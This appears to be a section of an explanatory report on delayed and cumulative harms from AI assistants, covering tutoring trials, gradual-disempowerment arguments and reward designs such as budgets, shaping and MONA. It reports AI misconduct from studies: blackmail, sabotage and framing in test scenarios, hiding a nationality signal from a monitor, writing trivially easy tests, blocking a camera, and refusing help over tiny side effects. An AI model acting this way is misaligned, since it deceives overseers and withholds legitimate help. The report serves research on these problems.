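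The case is good evidence that short-term ratings can mislead, as immediate feedback did in the experiments with simulated shoppers. It is weaker evidence about the limits of per-step signals, because flattery is visible in a single reply. Scoring each reply for sycophancy could have caught much of the problem, but OpenAI's release tests did not include such a score. OpenAI's account is also an early assessment by the company responsible, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed or how many users were harmed.

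In the earlier statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but not with false beliefs they never discover.

### Effects that take weeks or months to appear

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out what repeated use does to them. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a lasting benefit for users' well-being. Results in education are clearer, because schools already test students at the end of a course, but they are mixed.

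Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used the Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson, students worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside organization wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used the tutor.

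The classes with the tutor gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who started ahead benefited more. The benefit was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation of head start, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below.

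Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, also reports that the share of students' questions to the tutor that sought a direct solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. A judgement of how students used the tutor based only on the first week's conversations would have been too pessimistic.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues found the opposite in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence was weaker. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations,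 and the estimated losses were greater for first-generation university students.

Nobody could have detected that loss of participation by reading the transcript of a tutoring session. The tutor might have answered every question correctly and patiently while the student skipped a discussion or a practice quiz. A score for each reply would measure the quality of the help but not which other activities it replaced.

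These trials tested different ways of using a tutor, so their results don't contradict each other. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into lessons. Qualified teachers are scarce there, so lessons without the tutor may have been weaker. At the American university, students could use a tutor alongside a course that already had its own activities. The two groups also differed in age and subject, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

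Other trials suggest that how people use a tutor matters a lot. In a field experiment by Gallegos, guidance on how to learn with a course's AI assistant raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Gallegos attributes the gains more to this guidance than to adoption of the assistant. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning improved among 7,200 students over three semesters. Satisfaction and recorded engagement did not change, so a developer relying on either measure would have missed the benefit.

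A reply's value may depend on how it is used. The same explanation of fractions can help a student whose teacher discusses it afterwards and hold back a student who reads it instead of practising. To score the explanation, a developer would need to know how people use the model, and might need a different score for each setting.

### From many small harms to a catastrophe

Some researchers think small effects of AI could add up to a disaster. Discussions of *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, usually concern one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes an *accumulative* risk and compares it to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

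1. AI systems cause many disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, none of which is existential by itself.
2. These disruptions spread through connected economic, political and military systems and reinforce one another.
3. Over time they weaken society's ability to recover from shocks.
4. Below some threshold of resilience, even a modest shock can set off an irreversible collapse.

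To illustrate this, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and fake recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible.

The first two premises are plausible, since failures already spread through power grids and financial markets. The fourth is much harder to assess. The model lake's threshold follows from its equation, but nobody has such an equation for a society, and Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to other work. The third premise also requires damage to outpace repair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes, without demonstrating it, that the overall trend is downward.

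Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control without any triggering shock. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their interests through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
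3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Failures spread between systems, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

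Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with figures for the United States, where about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. They expect competition to drive the third, because a firm that insists on human workers and close human oversight will lose business to firms that do not.

The one-policy argument is weaker here because many developers and thousands of employers contribute to the outcome. A developer that held back might lose its customers to another. Scoring every AI system's steps would not reveal the problem, since each step could be a useful service that somebody wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

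Much depends on the third step. People who no longer work could still vote, own shares and receive payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these people might even be rich, but expect their influence over the economy to shrink. They also argue that a state that depends on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs its citizens' work.

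The rates Sharma and colleagues found are not direct evidence for or against this argument because, as they point out, gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. A well-informed person who acts on their own values can still lose a job, and with it some influence over the economy.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both accounts for saying too little about how societies respond to technology. In Jedlička's view, they extend current technical and economic trends and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organized for and against them, and changed how those technologies developed. Different countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, so there may be no single path.

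The criticism is partly right, but the two accounts say more about resistance than it suggests. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies replacing workers would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. But in both accounts resistance mostly fails or backfires, and neither explains in detail why.

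The disagreement resembles a dispute about b, the fraction of its phosphorus that the model lake loses each year, which the model holds constant. In this analogy, Jedlička expects people to clean up harder as the water gets worse, raising b, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the polluters' growing power to weaken the clean-up, lowering b. Jedlička gives examples of mechanisms that could counter disempowerment but does not estimate their strength, so the critique makes a steady slide into disempowerment less certain without showing that it is unlikely.

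Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the future safe, either. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before any such AI exists. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money.

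## How an agent could be trained to track these harms

Suppose a student brings one mathematics problem to an AI assistant on each of the 60 school nights in a term. The assistant can give a hint or a full worked solution. The student gives the solution a higher rating, since it is correct and saves half an hour. But each solution takes away some practice, and the student has to take the exam without the assistant. Trials of AI tutors have found both gains and losses in skill, so the student may not get worse. Where this kind of help does reduce skill, a developer would want training to discourage the assistant from giving it.

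If training uses only each night's rating, it favours the full solution on all 60 nights. Designers could change this in several ways.

| Design | What someone records | Who sets the numbers | Signal for each reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger with a budget | Solutions this student has had so far | School, parent or student | No charge within the budget, then a large penalty | Tested on simulated robots; a proposal for tutors |
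| Predictor of long-run harm | The student's work, and exam results of earlier students | Engineers who choose the outcome and train the predictor | The change in predicted harm | Parts tested separately; a proposal as a whole |
| Batch scoring | Replies to many students and their later results | Whoever chooses the measure for the batch | A share of the batch's score | Companies compare versions this way; mostly a proposal for scoring replies |
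| Policy-level reasoning | Nothing beyond the conversation | Authors of the developer's written principles | A judgement of how well the reply follows the principles | In use at Anthropic; published tests cover other harms |
| Short horizon with human approval | Whatever the approving person can see | The people who approve | Immediate approval, based on expected long-run effects | Tested in three small environments |

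### A ledger with a budget

Suppose the school allows 20 full solutions a term. As in *Sauté RL*, the assistant's state includes the number of solutions left, and exceeding the limit brings a large penalty. Twenty of the 60 problems are hard, spread evenly over the term. A solution is worth 3 units more than a hint on a hard problem and 1 unit more on an easy one. An assistant that used all its solutions on the first 20 nights would gain about 33 units, while one that saved them for the hard problems would gain 60. Training over the whole term can teach the assistant to save them.

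The ledger's weak point is that it counts each solution as one unit, even though a student who struggled for an hour before asking loses much less by seeing the solution than one who pasted in the whole worksheet. The assistant could also learn to give "hints" that contain everything except the last line. A student who runs out of units can open a second account or ask another company's chatbot, whose answers the ledger doesn't record. The ledger also requires storing a record of a child's requests for months.

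A toy simulation in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) shows why a limit might be needed even when each effect is tiny. A simulated person chooses among four options 10,000 times. All four give the same reward on average, and random outside influences keep changing how much the person values each one. Without an adviser, the person keeps choosing all four. When an AI adviser recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most, the person ends up choosing one option almost every time, even though each recommendation raises that option's value by only 1/200 of the size of the random influence.

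The nudges narrow the person's choices because they keep favouring the option that is already ahead, while random influences partly cancel. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1, up or down, typically leave a net change of about 100, while ten thousand nudges of only 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. The person's total reward also rose as the choices narrowed, so a measure of satisfaction would have made the adviser look successful.

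When Mitelut and colleagues put a hard limit on how far the adviser could shift the value of any option, the person's choices stayed more varied. They call this result trivial because the limit directly forbids most of the change. The simulation also assumes that advice changes values in this way, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show that real assistants have this effect.

### A predictor of long-run harm

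A designer could instead train a model on earlier students' records to predict how many exam marks a student will lose, and charge the assistant whenever a reply raises the prediction. This resembles a well-known technique called *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

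where γ is the discount factor. Here Φ would be minus the predicted loss of marks.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policy is best. The proof follows from adding up the extra rewards over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The last term is zero if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero. It also approaches zero if the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the same policy remains best.

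Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some environment. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to additions that lack the potential-based form. Suppose the assistant earned a point whenever the student's predicted mark rose and lost nothing when it fell. It could then confuse the student one night, clear up the confusion the next, and collect a point every two days. Potential-based shaping would cancel that gain by deducting a point on the first night.

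The same cancellation means shaping can't add a harm that the objective leaves out. Suppose a term has only three nights and γ = 1. The predicted loss starts at 0 marks, then goes to 2, 5 and 4, and the student actually loses 6 marks in the exam.

| Reward for harm | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, exam not in the objective | −2 | −3 | +1 | +4 | 0 |
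| Exam in the objective, no shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Exam in the objective, with shaping | −2 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −6 |
| Predicted change charged, no refund | −2 | −3 | +1 | 0 | −4 |

If the objective contains only the nightly ratings, shaping subtracts reward during the term and adds it all back at the end, so an assistant that ruined the student's algebra gets the same total from shaping as one that did no damage. If the objective already includes the exam, shaping lets the assistant learn on the first night that something went wrong, instead of working out in June which of its replies lowered the exam mark.

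The table's last row shows a different method, in which the designer keeps the charges but gives no refund. The assistant loses 4 points in total, so the predicted harm becomes part of the objective. This is the same as putting a value on the final state, which is one way to count harm that arrives after an episode. But the designer now depends on the predictor. When the exam was in the objective, the final −2 corrected the predicted loss of 4 marks to the true loss of 6. Now nothing corrects the error, and the assistant can raise its score with any reply that lowers the prediction without helping the student.

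Later work extends these results without removing the limitation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents, which are the situations in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If several companies' assistants compete for students by giving full solutions, and none would gain by stopping alone, shaping their rewards will leave that equilibrium in place.

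### Scoring replies in batches

Some harms show up only when someone compares replies to different students. Suppose 1,000 students ask for an idea for an essay on the same novel, and 700 of them get the same one. Each reply is good, but the teachers receive 700 similar essays. A designer could score the batch by the chance that two randomly chosen students got the same idea. As in the example of the two bridges, each reply's penalty is twice the share of students who received that idea. The penalty is 1.4 for each reply with the common idea and 0.1 for a reply with an idea that 5 percent of students received.

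This score would reward variety even when the rarer ideas are worse. The assistant could get a better score by giving 300 students excellent advice and the rest varied but poor ideas. The designer would also have to score the quality of each reply and decide how much quality to give up for variety.

To track fading skill, the designer could give two versions of the assistant to randomly chosen classes and compare exam results at the end of term. This measures the real outcome, but it produces only one comparison a term, and detecting small differences requires large samples. The trial in Sierra Leone, with 48 classes, had a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.23 standard deviations. A trial of the same design would need about 2,000 classes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions. Even then, the designer would learn which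 version was better but not which of the millions of replies caused the harm.

An average can also hide who was harmed. If 500 strong students gain 4 marks each and 500 weak students lose 3, the batch average rises by half a mark.

People can use what they learn from batches without turning it into a training score. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, explains that the company can see patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal. Anthropic can put lessons from these patterns into specific guidelines for the model. This is slower than an automatic score, but a person decides what the pattern means before the model learns from it.

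### Judging a reply as a policy

The model itself could also be taught to consider the whole batch. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". One example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably answer. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others, but it can help with tasks that let senders do little damage, even if most of them mean ill.

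The same exercise works for homework. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the steps to solve 3x + 7 = 22, and n of them are students with an exam coming. The rest are parents, teachers and other adults. A full solution is worth 1 unit to each sender but costs each of the n students 1.5 units in lost practice. A hint, with an offer of the solution, is worth 0.8 to each sender and costs each student 0.3. The totals are

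full solution: 1,000 − 1.5n
hint first: 800 − 0.3n.

The hint is better if at least 167 of the senders are students. This reasoning needs no record of past conversations, but the model has to guess n and to have learned that students practice less when they are given solutions.

The student's own statements can replace some of the guessing. Askell and Carlsmith regard reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

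Imagining 1,000 senders helps the model consider the variety of people who might send one message, which suits rare misuse and diffuse harm. For a student's sixtieth request, the model should instead imagine giving the same reply every night for a term. Anthropic does mention one kind of sequence, noting that thinking about policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Asking for the single best reply can also make matters worse when the harm comes from many people getting the same answer. If 1,000 students want an essay idea, the best policy is to give them different ones, so the model has to vary its answers on purpose.

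Most evidence on whether this kind of training carries over to new situations comes from tests of dramatic misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22 percent of runs on average. They then tried several kinds of further training.

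| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data contained only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. It also resembled the tests much less, since a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution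 and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

This is good evidence that explaining reasons can work better than showing examples, but weaker evidence that it would do so in the homework case. A model that stops to think can recognize blackmail as wrong, but nothing about the fortieth worked solution prompts it to stop and think. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from gaming its rewards when training encourages it to. If the assistant's other training rewards high nightly ratings, that training will work against the principles.

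Lindsey (2026), who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because training on reasons can carry over better than training on examples and still fail often. Lindsey also reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So a developer who finds no mention of the 1,000 senders in a model's written reasoning can't tell whether the model considered them.

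### Short horizons and human approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues for making the agent take account of less, whereas all the designs above try to make it take account of more. It aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. A long training horizon makes this possible because an early step can prepare a later one. People may not notice, especially if the agent finds strategies they don't understand.

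MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximizes its present reward plus everything it expects to earn later. A MONA agent maximizes only

present reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the agent acts. For the homework assistant, a teacher would rate each reply at once for how much it is likely to help the student by the end of term. Training would not pass later ratings back to earlier replies, and the exam result would never enter the reward.

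Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

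The same language model also reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. By design, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality always predicted it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to evade the monitor by conveying nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and it was about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

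The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Each block earned 1 point, so an agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both in, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it also cheated if the horizon was too long.

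An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Likewise, if students learned most from an assistant that let them fail three times before helping, but teachers disliked the idea, an assistant trained with MONA would never discover it. Because of this limitation, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, though they thought that much more capable ones might need it.

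MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. Flattery in one reply can still win approval, and the coding model could still cheat by writing code that only recognized the expected tests. A bigger problem for delayed harm is that the overseer may not know an action is harmful. If teachers don't know that worked solutions weaken students, they will approve those solutions every night.

Showing the overseer what happened later, as RLHS does with simulated outcomes, can let the agent cheat again. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loans, basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each rewritten application. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. They warn that a prediction market could have the same effect, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict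 a high score without objecting to the signal.

Teachers could still learn from trials of other tutors and change what they approve. They could also use the predictor of lost marks, and short-sighted training would remove one of its limitations. In the three-night example, a far-sighted assistant loses 2 points on the first night but gets them all back at the exam, so the penalty can't change its best policy. A short-sighted assistant doesn't count the points returned later, so the penalty does affect its behavior. A shadow price would work in the same way, since it penalizes future damage immediately. But if the company retrained the predictor each term on its own assistant's results, outcomes would again influence the reward, though more slowly.

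A budget works poorly with short-sighted training, because an assistant that considers only the present night has no reason to save solutions and would use all 20 in the first 20 nights.

### Gaming the measure and acquiring long-range aims

In the loan experiment, the monitor's penalty fell almost to zero while the model's decisions still depended on nationality. This supports a general objection to training agents on measures of harm, because an assistant trained to keep the harm recorded in its ledger low, or its predicted outcomes good, might likewise learn to hide the harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

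One reply is to keep some measure out of training. The researchers had a second set of tests that the coding model was never trained to pass, and they used it to find that the model was cheating. A school could likewise use the exam to check the assistant but never to reward it. The assistant then can't learn from the exam, so the developer has to choose between using the best measure of harm for training and keeping it for inspection. With many students, the developer could train on exam results from some classes and keep the rest for inspection, though this wouldn't help if the assistant learned to teach narrowly to the exam.

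Training an agent on distant outcomes may also give it long-range aims. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent has a *control incentive* over anything that would raise its score if the agent could set it directly. They prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the present state, reward and approval. If an assistant loses points for poor exam marks, a penalty meant to protect the student's algebra also gives the assistant an incentive to influence much of the student's school life. It could gain by steering the student towards an easier course, or by discouraging the student from using a rival tutor that might get the blame or the credit.

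The danger grows with the length of the horizon and with how much the agent can influence, so a tutor scored over one term is a much smaller risk than an agent that runs a company for years. Designers can also use an intermediate horizon, in which the agent plans a few steps ahead and relies on approval for the rest. But a short horizon removes only the incentive to pursue distant aims that comes from training. A model might still pursue them because of the character it has acquired in other ways, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for policy-level reasoning, which deliberately teaches the model to value people's long-term interests. Askell and Carlsmith try to contain the risk by asking Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values, but this protection depends on the same kind of training as those values.

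### Refusing too much, and who sets the budget

Whether an agent that counts every small harm ends up refusing nearly everything depends on how it counts. Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems predict how each action will affect the goals a person can pursue in future. If an action would lower the value of a goal, they multiply the remaining value by a penalty factor. Suppose a student's algebra and essay writing are each worth 10, and the factor is 0.5. A reply that raises essay writing to 14 and lowers algebra to 7 increases the plain total from 20 to 21, but the penalized total falls to 14 + 3.5 = 17.5. The penalty is intended to keep a gain in one ability from making up for the loss of another.

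But if algebra falls only from 10 to 9.99, its penalized value is about 5. A loss of 0.01 lowers the value by about 5 units, so the assistant would refuse almost any help that had the slightest side effect. A penalty proportional to the loss avoids this. The assistant would still give a reply that does 1 unit of good and 0.01 of harm, and the harm would still add up over thousands of replies. Excessive refusal therefore comes from treating every loss as a violation, and a designer can count small harms without doing that.

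Proportional penalties do not settle whether the assistant should overrule the student. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems must increasingly make these judgements, because people often fail to notice when they are losing control. But a student told at eleven at night that a hint is better for them may reasonably feel insulted. Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude against lecturing, excessive caution and condescension about people's ability to decide for themselves, and say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Their standard of what a person would endorse on reflection is sensible for adults, though the assistant has to guess what that would be. It is harder to apply to a twelve-year-old, whose parents and teachers may disagree with the child and with one another.

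The student could instead set the budget at the start of term, much as Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose in advance where to stop. The assistant would then enforce the student's own decision. The student may still want to change the budget the night before a deadline, and the designer must decide whether to allow that.

Someone has to choose the limit on worked solutions, and research alone can't settle it. A trial might show that 20 solutions a term lower the average student's score by two marks and 40 lower it by five, but not whether three marks are worth ten hours of free time. A company that earns money from frequent use may prefer a high limit, while a low one most harms students with nobody at home to help them. Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking an AI system's actions against widely accepted human rights, but a right to education doesn't specify how many worked solutions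 a student should get.

Designs without an explicit budget involve the same choice, but it is harder to see. A teacher who approves hints and marks down solutions is trading students' free time for exam results. People who write a constitution make the same trade when they decide which kinds of reliance are acceptable. A written budget is cruder than either method, but parents and students can see the number and argue for a different one.
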